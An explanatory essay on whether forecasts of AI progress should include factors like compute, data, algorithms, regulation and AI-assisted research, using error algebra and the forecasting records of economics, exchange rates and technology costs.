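# Should forecasts of AI progress leave out factors that feel obviously important?

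## What an AI forecast predicts and what it can leave out

An AI forecast is an estimate of what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, or of when they will be able to do a particular thing. AI companies, governments and independent researchers make and use such forecasts, for instance to judge how soon safety measures have to be ready. A factor is anything that affects AI progress and could have its own term in a forecast. Examples include how many chips companies buy, what better methods researchers find, whether good training text runs short, what laws legislatures pass, and, lately, how much of the research AI systems do themselves. A forecaster can include a factor or leave it out, and it isn't obvious which choice gives the better prediction.

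### What forecasters try to predict

The most familiar target is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a marking scheme. Scores are easy to collect but hard to forecast far ahead, because they can't rise above 100%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that individual benchmarks saturate faster and faster, which leaves no common scale for comparing a 2019 model with a recent one. One remedy is to pool many benchmarks into an index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) published by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

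Kwa and colleagues, most of whom work at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, proposed a different remedy called the time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the AI completes half the time, unless the forecaster states another rate. They timed skilled professionals on most of a set of 170 tasks, which took from about a second to many hours, and ran 13 AI models on the same set. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its chance of success to how long a task takes a person, then found the task length at which that chance was 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of March 2025, had a time horizon of around 50 minutes.

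A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, not to how long the AI works. AI systems usually finish several times faster than a person would, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The measure doesn't cover every kind of two-hour work, because the tasks are mostly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, all neatly specified, and the person in the comparison is new to the project. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

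Some forecasts are about what goes into an AI system rather than what it can do. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and for the leading language models it has been growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. Pretraining loss falls between input and ability. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it does so. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The loss doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code or solve science problems.

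Forecasts also give dates for milestones, which get most of the public attention. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI for which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Each forecast gives probabilities for a range of dates. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) contains a separate forecast from each author. Daniel Kokotajlo put even odds on the Automated Coder arriving by November 2027. Eli Lifland put even odds on it arriving by January 2030, with a one-in-ten chance that it would not arrive before October 2070. They use the same model, so their forecasts differ because of the numbers each feeds into it and the adjustments each makes afterwards. By November 2026 the group was also forecasting the automation of AI research.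 In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

### Extending a line or modelling the causes

A trend extrapolation extends a line fitted to past data without modelling what causes the trend. For example, Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and extended that line until it reached month-long tasks, between late 2028 and early 2031. A structural model represents the causes of progress and how they interact. In the AI Futures Model, for example, chips, human researchers and AI assistance all speed up AI research, which produces better AI that can assist more. Ajeya Cotra's earlier Bio Anchors framework, which tied the arrival of transformative AI to the compute needed to train it, is also a structural model.

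Structural models and extrapolations both need parameters, numbers that somebody must estimate or guess, though extrapolations usually need fewer. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead present a small extrapolation beside their full model. It uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI help than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track uplift minus one. Kokotajlo's three parameters are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives a date of May 2028.

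In the full model, the doubling time shortens as AI takes over more coding tasks, and the pace of research changes with the supply of chips and the number of human researchers. Yet Lifland and colleagues report that the three-parameter version gives similar results. If that holds up, a reader might fairly ask why the full model includes the extra factors.

### Compute, algorithms and scaling laws

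Most forecasts of AI progress rely in some way on two quantities, training compute and algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If last year's methods needed three units of compute to reach a certain score and this year's need one, algorithms have become three times as efficient.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a company trains its new model with 4 times the compute of its last one, and its algorithms have become 3 times as efficient, the new model has 12 times the effective compute. A rival still using the old methods would need 12 times the original compute to match it. Forecasters often count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so that they can add instead of multiplying. In this example, compute contributes about 0.6 and algorithms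 about 0.5, for a total of 1.1. Using a single multiplier for algorithms is a simplification, since some methods help large models more than small ones.

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's prediction error, or loss, to its size and the compute and data used to train it. Researchers train models at different scales with the same recipe, record the loss of each, and fit a curve. A developer can then use the curve to estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models this way in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*.

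Things people care about, such as benchmark scores, are harder to predict than loss, and researchers have mostly considered such predictions unreliable. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They predict scores directly from the training budget, without using loss. They find that, for a fixed ratio of training text to model size, the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple power law, meaning that it varies as a fixed power of the training budget.

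### Three ways to leave a factor out

That condition about a fixed ratio is one way to leave out a factor, and it is easy to confuse with two others that have quite different consequences.

A trend already includes the effects of any factor that was at work while the data accumulated. METR's seven-month doubling time, for example, reflects the many algorithmic breakthroughs researchers made between 2019 and 2025. A forecaster who extends the trend doesn't need to know what the next breakthrough will be, but does assume that breakthroughs will keep coming at about the same rate. Regulation can work the same way. If governments slowly tightened their rules during those years, the forecaster assumes they will keep tightening them at that speed.

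Structural models can also account for a factor without giving it a separate term, and data is the best example. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took the publicly known training recipe and the public text collection of each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and compared how much compute each needed to do equally well on a set of fairly easy tests. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better models for a 3.7-fold gain. The split may differ for the far larger models that leading companies train, but a single number for "algorithmic progress" in a forecast probably includes a great deal of improvement in data. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Model implicitly treats progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms. Lifland guesses that a separate term for data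 would make the forecast dates a bit later.

A forecast that extends a trend can leave out a factor only while that factor keeps its pace. When the pace changes, the result can be a trend break, a lasting change in slope. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration in several measures that seems to coincide with the first reasoning models in 2024, though perhaps not on tasks where answers are hard to check. The break in pretraining loss is sharper. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight segments to OpenAI's published figures for its own models. On a logarithmic measure, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A line fitted to the earlier years would have included the effects of every cause then at work,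 but it would have badly underestimated how fast the loss fell afterwards.

A forecaster can instead hold a factor constant, fixing it at its present value so that it contributes no further change. Scaling laws treat algorithms this way, because every model in the series uses the same recipe. "Leaving out breakthroughs" can therefore mean assuming that breakthroughs continue or assuming that they stop. In the worked example above, the first assumption gives 12 times the effective compute and the second gives 4 times. Krajewski and colleagues hold data constant relative to model size, so their formula does not apply to a company that runs short of text and has to train a bigger model on the same amount. Holding regulation constant means assuming that today's laws stay in force and that no legislature adds to them, whatever the recent trend.

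A forecaster can also assume a factor away and say so. The result is a conditional forecast, which holds only if the stated assumption does. Forecasters usually treat regulation this way. The AI Futures Project now gives dates for the case where AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible and no government slows it. Forecasters can do the same for data ("if text written by AI systems can stand in for human writing") and for breakthroughs ("unless somebody finds a new method").

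A forecast needs to state any condition it depends on. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the group's earlier forecasts were unclear about this. Its supplementary notes implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, while some of the authors had been assuming there would be none. One reader could have taken a date as a prediction of what would happen, and another as a prediction of what would happen without such slowdowns. The difference also affects scoring. If a forecast relies on a trend that already includes the effects of regulation, and a government then halts a training run, the forecast was wrong. If the forecast was conditional on no such halt, nobody can score it, and a reader who wants to know what will happen has to estimate the odds of a halt.

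### Accuracy and the other uses of a model

Naming a factor explicitly may or may not make a forecast more accurate, meaning closer to what later happens. Naming it is appealing because the factor is real, but doing so adds at least one parameter, which may be very poorly known. For example, an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter estimates algorithmic progress at around 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. Over two years, the low end of that interval gives a 4-fold gain and the high end a 2,500-fold gain.

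A model can include the right factor and still get its size wrong. The AI Futures Model accounts for AI speeding up AI research. In November 2026 METR published an estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues took to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it had historically been. Less than three months earlier, their model had given that under a 4% chance, even with the most aggressive author's parameters. A line with a fixed slope could not have allowed for the speed-up at all, so this result doesn't favor simpler forecasts.

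After the model failed, its makers could search its parameters and assumptions for the cause, although they came to no strong conclusion. A model can be useful in this way even when its forecasts are wrong. Patel and Han's experiment doesn't forecast anything by itself, but it provides some evidence about why AI models improved, which is relevant to whether money is better spent on data or on researchers. A trend line can predict progress very well without helping to answer that question.

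Comparing policies is another use. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) contains about the smallest structural model possible:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

If compute growth halves, the formula halves the growth of the time horizon too, so a seven-month doubling time becomes fourteen months. The formula may well be wrong, since it combines everything except compute into one fixed ratio. But it can be used to estimate the effect of a cap on compute, while the plain trend line gives the same date with or without the cap.

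## Testing whether a factor would improve the forecast

To add a factor to a forecast, a forecaster has to guess what the factor will do. A bad enough guess makes the forecast worse, even if the factor drives AI progress. Simple algebra shows how good the guess has to be.

### What each choice costs

Suppose a forecaster has extended a trend in effective compute two years ahead and wonders whether to add a term for algorithmic breakthroughs. The trend already includes breakthroughs at their usual rate, so it can miss only a departure from that rate. Let u be the departure over the two years, in orders of magnitude. If u is 0.5, algorithms have improved about three times as much as the trend implied, and if u is −0.5, about a third as much. Over many two-year periods u averages zero, because the trend line runs through the middle of the data. Its variance, Var(u), is therefore the average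 of its square. The examples below use an invented variance of 0.25, which makes a typical departure half an order of magnitude.

Let c be the effect of one unit of u on the target. Here c is exactly 1, because each extra order of magnitude from algorithms adds one order of magnitude to effective compute. If the target were the time horizon, the forecaster would have to estimate c.

A forecaster who leaves breakthroughs out misses by c × u, so the average squared error is

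c² × Var(u)

A forecaster who includes them makes a guess, û, adds c × û to the trend, and misses by c × (u − û). The average squared error is then

c² × Var(u − û) + the error from estimating c

The forecast will have other errors too, but as long as they are unrelated to u and û they are the same either way.

Leaving aside the estimate of c for now, including the factor helps only if Var(u − û) is smaller than Var(u), which means the guesses must be closer to the truth than always guessing "no departure" would be. *On the usefulness of macroeconomic forecasts as inputs to forecasting models* (Ashley, 1983) showed that this test holds for several types of model, and applied it to macroeconomic forecasts from a variety of sources. With a few exceptions, forecasts more than a quarter or two ahead commonly failed. Ashley's explanation was that medium-range forecasts of things like the growth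 of national output were no better than the historical average, or that modellers could not safely use them at full strength, or both. These forecasts failed even though the growth of national output clearly affects the rest of the economy. A later paper, *Testing for the usefulness of forecasts* (2011), calls the criterion Ashley's index and adds three formal tests of whether forecasts meet it.

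### How good the guess has to be

The variance of the miss expands to

Var(u − û) = Var(u) + Var(û) − 2 × Cov(u, û)

where the covariance, Cov, measures how far the guess and the outcome move together. Suppose the guesses vary as much as the factor does, so that both variances equal V. The covariance is then ρV, where ρ is the correlation between guess and outcome, and the whole expression becomes 2V(1 − ρ). That is smaller than V only when ρ is above 0.5.

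The threshold surprises people because a correlation of 0.3 does reflect useful knowledge. But adding the guess also adds a new source of variation to the forecast, and at 0.3 that variation increases the error more than the knowledge reduces it. With V at 0.25, adding the guess raises the squared error from 0.25 to 0.35. At a correlation of 0.8, it lowers the error to 0.10.

A forecaster can make a weak guess useful by shrinking it towards zero. If the forecaster multiplies every guess by k before adding it, the squared error is V(1 + k² − 2kρ), which is smallest when k equals ρ. A guess with a correlation of 0.3 should therefore be multiplied by 0.3, so a hunch that a factor will add one order of magnitude raises the forecast by only 0.3 orders of magnitude.

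| Correlation of guess with outcome | Factor left out | Guess added in full | Guess multiplied by the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Forecasters of AI progress rarely have a long enough record of guessing at departures from trend to calculate ρ. But a rough estimate is often enough, because shrinking helps for any k below twice the correlation. Multiplying by a half is the same as averaging the forecast that includes the factor with the forecast that omits it, and this beats leaving the factor out whenever ρ is above 0.25. An overconfident forecaster can still do worse than by leaving the factor out. For example, someone who multiplies by 0.8 because they believe the correlation is 0.8, when it is really 0.3, has an error of 0.29.

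Weather forecasters use the same arithmetic. In its user guide, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2015) measures departures from the long-run average weather for the date. A forecast whose departures correlate at 50% with the real ones has the same error as simply predicting the long-run average. When the correlation is zero, the typical error is 41% larger than that, because the squared error doubles and the square root of 2 is about 1.41. The guide also gives the correlation as the best factor for shrinking the forecast's departures.

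The weather guide also describes a problem that applies to forecasting breakthroughs at particular dates. A forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place is penalized twice, once for the storm that didn't come and once for the storm it missed. Likewise, a forecaster who predicts a jump in 2027 that arrives in 2028 gets both years wrong, while someone who predicted no jump gets only 2028 wrong. ECMWF wants its weather model to produce storms as strong and as frequent as real ones, but it recommends damping the forecasts that go out to users. Similarly, a structural model of AI progress can simulate breakthroughs of realistic size at random dates, while the published central estimate averages over all the simulations.

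### A dozen models, and inputs that rise together

The calculation so far has treated c as known. If the forecaster's estimate of c has a standard error s, meaning a typical miss of that size, including the factor also adds s² × Var(û) to the squared error. (This assumes that the miss in c has nothing to do with the guess.) The full-strength guess then helps only when

ρ > 0.5 + 0.5 × (s/c)²

If s is half as large as c, the correlation has to exceed 0.625. If s is as large as c, even a perfect guess would not improve the forecast.

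*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) finds the same limit in regression. It splits a model's expected error into noise that no model can remove, the squared bias from using a wrong model, and the variance from estimating parameters on a limited sample. Leaving out a true cause adds bias but avoids the variance from estimating its effect. The paper's appendix shows that a regression that omits a real cause predicts better than the correct one when the data are noisy, when the omitted effect is small, when the inputs correlate strongly with each other, and when the sample is small or the omitted input has varied little. For a single omitted input, Shmueli's inequality holds when the true effect is smaller than the standard error of its estimate.

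AI data meet most of those conditions. Forecasters usually fit their trends to frontier models, the strongest available when released, and there may be only a dozen or so. Their inputs also rise together. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted two general measures of ability from either release date or training compute, and each of the four fits accounted for more than 91% of the variation. They see no inherent reason for the date to affect performance, and suspect that it stands in for both growing compute and better algorithms.

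If date and compute both fit that well, it is hard to estimate their separate effects from the data. Suppose the logarithm of compute correlates with the date at 0.95. Only about a tenth of the variation in compute is then independent of the date, and the standard error on compute's separate effect is about three times what it would be if the two were unrelated. A model with both terms may well predict worse than a model with the date alone, even though compute, unlike the date, causes progress. The date-only model keeps this advantage only while compute keeps rising with the date.

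With few data points, a forecaster also risks overfitting, which means tuning a model to accidents of the sample that will not recur. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to predict AI models' time horizons from their benchmark scores, fitting on about 60% of the models and checking on the rest. An index that combined 38 benchmarks accounted for 85% of the variation, while FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, accounted for 97% by itself. But only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and Ho and colleagues warn that high correlations are easy to get with so few. The median for single benchmarks was 62%, and two of them gave worse predictions than simply using the average. A forecaster who tried every benchmark and kept the best would have chosen FrontierMath, perhaps only because of luck.

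Searching through many candidate factors makes such luck likely. Of twenty factors with no real effect, one on average will pass the usual 5% significance test. In *Seeing into the Future*, the economists Castle and Hendry explain that if an irrelevant variable gets into a forecast this way and later moves suddenly, the forecast moves with it but the target doesn't. Still, the research they review recommends looser thresholds of 10% or 16%, because a strict test also throws out real causes with modest effects.

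A backtest fits each version only on data up to some past date and scores it on what came after. A dozen models are usually too few for this to show whether a factor helps. Ashley, in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, points out that if the errors are independent and normally distributed, a standard table of the F distribution gives the improvement needed. With twelve test errors for each version, one version's mean squared error has to be about 2.7 times the other's for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The excellent guess in the table above, with its correlation of 0.8, cut the error by a factor of only 2.5, even before counting the noise that both versions share. Consecutive errors also tend to be similar, so twelve of them contain less information than twelve independent ones. A failed significance test is therefore weak evidence that a factor is useless.

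A backtest can also make a factor look more useful than it is by using numbers that nobody had at the time. In Shmueli's example, the barrel a wine was aged in helps explain its quality, but it cannot help a forecaster predict that quality while the grapes are still on the vine. Similarly, a backtest that uses the actual training compute of each later model measures how well compute explains ability, not how well a forecaster could have predicted ability while also having to guess the compute. The compute figure may be unavailable even afterwards. Pimpale and colleagues used only the release date for their final forecasts because developers no longer publish the training compute of most frontier models.

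### Double counting

Defining u as a departure from trend guards against double counting. In the previous section's example, a company's effective compute grew 12-fold between two models, 4-fold from compute and 3-fold from algorithms. Someone who extends that trend by one more model and then multiplies by 3 to account for future breakthroughs gets 36, which counts algorithmic progress twice because the 12 already includes it. The extra term should contain only the difference between future breakthroughs and past ones. If no difference is expected, the term is zero.

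A forecast can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a trend has recently become steeper, and a forecaster bends the fitted curve upwards to match, then adds a multiplier for AI systems speeding up AI research. If the speed-up is what made the trend steeper, the forecast includes it twice. This could happen with the break in OpenAI's pretraining loss in early 2026, if a forecaster extended the new, steeper slope and still added something for AI assistance. To avoid this, the forecaster has to decide how much of the recent slope is due to the speed-up and remove that part from the baseline before adding the multiplier.

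Finally, factors can overlap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without individual improvements from past years, and calculated how much compute each improvement saved. Multiplying the separate savings gave a 21.7-fold gain over an older type of network, but applying the improvements together gave a 7.9-fold gain. A forecast that treated these improvements as separate factors would have been too high by a factor of almost three, although each estimate was right by itself. They also found evidence that some algorithmic gains grow with compute, so much of the apparent algorithmic progress over time may come from increased compute. If so, a forecast that slows compute growth but lets algorithms improve at their old pace would include gains that depended on the lost compute.

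### When leaving a factor out ruins the forecast

The algebra above assumes that u averages zero. If it doesn't, the case for leaving the factor out may no longer hold. If m is the new average departure, omitting the factor adds c² × (Var(u) + m²) to the expected squared error. With Var(u) still at 0.25 and m at one order of magnitude, that error rises from 0.25 to 1.25. A forecaster who foresaw the change but badly underestimated it, and so added a fixed correction of only 0.6, would reduce the error to 0.41. Any correction with the right sign and less than twice the true size is an improvement. A crude guess that would have made the forecast worse while the factor was fluctuating around its trend can therefore improve it considerably once the trend itself has changed.

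This can happen when the factor leaves its past range. Shmueli's list includes inputs that have barely varied among those a forecaster does well to omit, because the data can't show what they do. But a shortage of training text or electricity that has never yet held anyone back will also have barely varied, and the past data are no evidence of what will happen when it starts to limit progress. A backtest will favour omitting it however large its future effect. The forecaster has to estimate c from something other than the trend, such as experiments or engineering limits.

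A factor that adds little to a forecast now can also become important later. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* plots compute and the time horizon together, and the two lines have nearly the same slope. As long as both trends continue, a forecaster can ignore compute and lose almost no accuracy, but this is no longer true if compute growth slows. The paper's model assumes that the compute available for experiments also limits algorithmic progress, so a compute slowdown would slow algorithmic progress too.

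The third danger is a factor whose effect compounds. The compute-slowdown paper excludes this by assumption. Its formula holds only until a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI algorithms fast enough that progress accelerates without extra compute. An ordinary factor's departures from its trend tend to cancel out over time, but these build on each other. Suppose AI help makes research 10% faster now, and the extra speed doubles every six months. A trend line that leaves this out is behind by less than three weeks of normal progress after half a year, nine months after two years, and almost thirteen years after four. An early backtest would therefore find almost no error from leaving the factor out. Including it doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because the result depends heavily on the growth rate. If the extra speed doubles every year instead, the four-year gap is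 under two years. A forecast that includes the factor needs a wide range of growth rates, since a single guess could put it off by a decade.

Economists have repeatedly found that modelling the causes doesn't, in general, protect a forecast from breaks. Castle and Hendry explain that a model with the right causes provably beats one without them when averages stay constant, but that this result fails when averages shift and the model is not quite right. Many economic models assume that the economy will return to a built-in normal level. When the actual level shifted in the 2008 recession, forecasts of American output two years ahead kept predicting a return towards the old path. Castle and Hendry call the chart of these forecasts a hedgehog, because the failed forecasts stick out like spines.

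Castle and Hendry favour a fairly simple remedy. After a break, the forecaster can add the latest error to the next forecast, or predict that growth will continue at its average over the last few periods. These methods don't model causes, yet one of them forecast British output in 2008–2012 much better than a conventional model did. For AI, this would mean refitting the line to the recent, steeper data without waiting for anyone to explain the change. The forecasts have a wider range of error, and they can adjust only after the break has shown up in the data. No method protects against a shift that comes after the forecast. In simulations that Castle and Hendry cite, averaging a model of causes with two simpler methods often came close to the lowest error.

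A forecaster who leaves a factor out of the central estimate still has to include it in the uncertainty around that estimate, because c² × Var(u) remains. Software calculates error ranges as though the chosen model were true, and Castle and Hendry show how misleading this can be. A straight trend and a model that lets shocks accumulate give nearly the same central forecast of output up to 2030, but the trend's range is far narrower.

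### A checklist for each factor

1. Estimate what the factor already contributes to the fitted trend, and forecast only the departure from that.
2. Look for another term, or a recent bend in the baseline, that already includes the same effect.
3. Ask whether the factor will leave its past range, reverse or feed on itself before the forecast date. If it probably will, include it, even with a rough number. The correction helps if it has the right sign and is less than twice the true size.
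4. If the factor will probably keep wandering around its trend, compare past guesses about it with a guess of "no departure". Add a guess at full strength only if its correlation with the outcome is above 0.5, and higher still if c is uncertain.
5. Shrink a weaker guess by its correlation. When the correlation is anybody's guess, average the forecasts with and without the factor.
6. Leave the factor out of the central estimate if the standard error of its effect is as large as the effect, unless step 3 applies.
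7. Use only numbers that a forecaster would have on the forecast date, in backtests as well.
8. Widen the error range for whatever stays out, or state the condition under which the forecast holds.

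## Checking the record of simple and complex forecasts in other fields

A dozen AI models are too few to show whether extra factors help a forecast, but other fields have scored forecasts against outcomes for decades, sometimes over thousands of cases. Simple methods have a strong record in business and economics, though it looks weaker now than it did ten years ago. The best-known success of causal models is in climate science.

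### Reviews and competitions

Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, collected 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods from 32 papers. The simple method was more accurate, or about as accurate, in 81 of them. Across the 25 papers that gave figures, complex methods had errors 27% larger on average. Green and Armstrong call this estimate crude because the studies define simplicity in different ways.

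In the review, a method counts as simple if the people who use the forecast can understand it, however many variables it has, so a simple method need not leave factors out. Two of the review's cases show that extra variables can go with larger or smaller errors. When researchers forecast the audiences of televised sports events from 34 past observations, a regression with one variable had 37% less error than regressions with two or three. But when Andreas Graefe added up all 27 variables from nine established models of US presidential elections, giving each the same weight, his forecasts had 29% less error than the best of the nine models.

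One model estimated its weights by regression, and the other weighted its variables equally. With only 34 observations, a regression estimates each effect too imprecisely for the extra variables to pass the inclusion test. Equal weighting avoids this problem because the forecaster needs to know only the direction of each variable's effect. The psychologists Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed in 1974 that the exact weights can matter very little. Even formulas with random weights predicted better than human judges, as long as the signs were right. A short record is therefore a good reason not to estimate many effects from it, but a weaker reason to leave out causes whose direction is clear.

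Even the best-known advocates of simplicity don't recommend ignoring important factors. In *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (2016), Armstrong, Green and Graefe tell forecasters to be conservative, by which they mean using all the relevant knowledge about the past and present. Green and Armstrong also recommend splitting a problem into parts if the parts respond to different causes and good information exists about each. They warn that splitting may not help when there are few data on each part, and that multiplying the parts together can multiply their errors. Forecasts of effective compute carry this risk because effective compute is the product of other quantities.

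The largest tests are the M competitions, which the statistician Spyros Makridakis began around 1980. The organisers publish the early part of many data series, mostly from business and economics, and score entrants' forecasts of the rest. Green and Armstrong calculate that in the first competition, the two simplest suitable methods had 34% less error on average than the more complex ones. One of the two predicted no change apart from the season, and the other predicted an average of past values that gave more weight to recent ones. The advantage fell to 27% in the second competition and about 1% in the third. Green and Armstrong suspect that entrants had learnt by then to submit simple methods.

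The fourth competition, M4, had 100,000 series in 2018, and the winning entry combined a standard smoothing method with a neural network. Its error was nearly 10% lower than that of the main benchmark, an average of three smoothing methods. Most of the other leading entries were also combinations, while all six entries that used only machine learning did worse than the benchmark. In the fifth competition, M5, in 2020, entrants forecast daily sales of about 3,000 products in ten Walmart stores. Machine learning won clearly, and the best entry beat the best simple benchmark by about 22%. Green and Armstrong wrote in 2015 that, as far as they knew, the need for complexity had not arisen, but the M5 results show that it now has, at least for forecasting shop sales.

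M5 also shows that complex methods need plenty of relevant data. The winners trained models on thousands of related products at once, so sales of one yoghurt helped them forecast sales of another. They could also use prices and holidays, which a shop knows in advance. Even so, only about one team in thirteen beat the best simple benchmark.

### Exchange rates

A causal model can fail because its inputs were wrong or because its estimates of their effects were wrong. The usual way to tell which is to score the model again with the inputs that actually occurred. If it still fails, wrong inputs don't explain the failure.

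Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, ran the most famous test of this kind on three leading models. The models explained exchange rates by differences between countries in money supply, income, interest rates and expected inflation, and in one case by trade balances as well. Meese and Rogoff fitted each model to monthly data from March 1973, forecast the dollar's exchange rate up to a year ahead, then added another month of data and fitted it again. The first forecasts date from November 1976 and the data end in June 1981. A real forecaster would also have had to predict future money supplies and interest rates, but Meese and Rogoff used the true values to give the models an advantage.

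The models still did no better than a forecast of no change. In the version that uses price levels instead of money supplies, the no-change forecast of the dollar–mark rate a year ahead had a typical error of 13%, compared with 15% to 18% for the three models. Some variants did slightly better than no change for one currency or one horizon, but none did so consistently.

Small samples could have produced bad estimates of the effects, so in a companion paper, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), Meese and Rogoff replaced the estimates with a wide range of values from theory and earlier research. The models still lost at horizons under a year. They suspected that the relationships had shifted during the 1970s, after two oil shocks and changes in government policy, or that the models had left out or mismeasured something important, but they could not determine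 which.

Twenty-five years later, in *Comment on "Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think"* (2008), Rogoff wrote that the result had held up surprisingly well. He noted two exceptions. The models seemed to beat a forecast of no change at horizons of more than two years, and the currencies of commodity exporters such as Australia and Canada did follow commodity prices.

More recent evidence is more favorable to the models. *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think* (Engel and Wu, 2024) fits a fairly standard model, with added measures of global financial stress, to the dollar's rate against other major currencies from 1999 to 2023. The model accounts for 25% to 40% of the monthly changes against most of those currencies. It fits badly in the 1970s and 1980s and better in almost every later period. Engel and Wu attribute the improvement to central banks, which they think made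 exchange rates less prone to self-fulfilling expectations by targeting inflation credibly.

Their model also passes a test against a no-change forecast in the later periods, but the test adjusts in the model's favor because the model has parameters to estimate and the no-change forecast has none. Rogoff had pointed out in 2008 that a model can pass this test while having the larger error, and wondered whether the adjustment was sometimes too generous. Passing the test is better evidence that the causes are real than that including them makes a forecast more accurate.

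### The falling cost of technologies

Technology costs are a closer comparison for AI progress, since many of them fall at a fairly steady percentage rate for decades. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas for predicting costs on 62 technologies, including transistors and beer. It tested each formula by forecasting later costs from a series of past years, using only the data up to each year.

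Under a generalised Moore's law, cost falls by the same percentage every year, so the date is the only input. Under Wright's law, which dates from 1936, cost depends on how many units the industry has ever made, perhaps because producers learn by producing. Only Wright's law represents a cause. Of the formulas tested, it forecast best, but only by a little, even though the test gave it the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

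The reason is that production of nearly every technology also grew exponentially. When production rises at a steady rate, the two laws give almost the same forecast, just as release date and training compute do for AI models. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws' errors usually had the same sign and similar size, so knowing production seldom helped a forecaster avoid the errors of a forecast based on the date.

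Adding a second input made the forecasts worse. A formula that combined date and cumulative production fitted past data well, but its errors on later data were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the main comparison. Another, using cumulative and annual production, did worse than Wright's law at long horizons, which they attribute to its extra parameter. But their data include few cases where production departed from exponential growth. They note that if production of solar panels suddenly grew faster, Wright's law would predict a faster fall in cost, while Moore's law would predict the same rate as before. Moore's law might do badly in that case, but we can't tell how badly from data on these 62 technologies.

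### Error bars that widen with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how wrong such forecasts usually are. They start with the logarithm of a technology's cost, y. Each year y changes by an average amount μ, the trend, plus a random shock n:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Each shock moves the cost permanently, so the next year starts from wherever the last one ended. To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster takes the latest cost and adds τ times the estimated trend, μ̂. The error has two parts:

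error = τ × (μ − μ̂) + the sum of the next τ shocks

Suppose the shocks are independent, with variance K². The τ future shocks add τ × K² to the average squared error. The estimate of the trend is also off, because it comes from only m past yearly changes, each with its own shock. Its variance is K²/m, and the forecast multiplies the miss by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ². In total:

average squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

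With five past changes, the squared error is 1.2K² one year ahead, 10K² five years ahead and 100K² twenty years ahead. The second term equals the first when the forecast looks as far ahead as the data go back, and is larger beyond that. Because the forecaster also has to estimate K, the squared error must also be multiplied by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for five changes and about 1.15 for sixteen.

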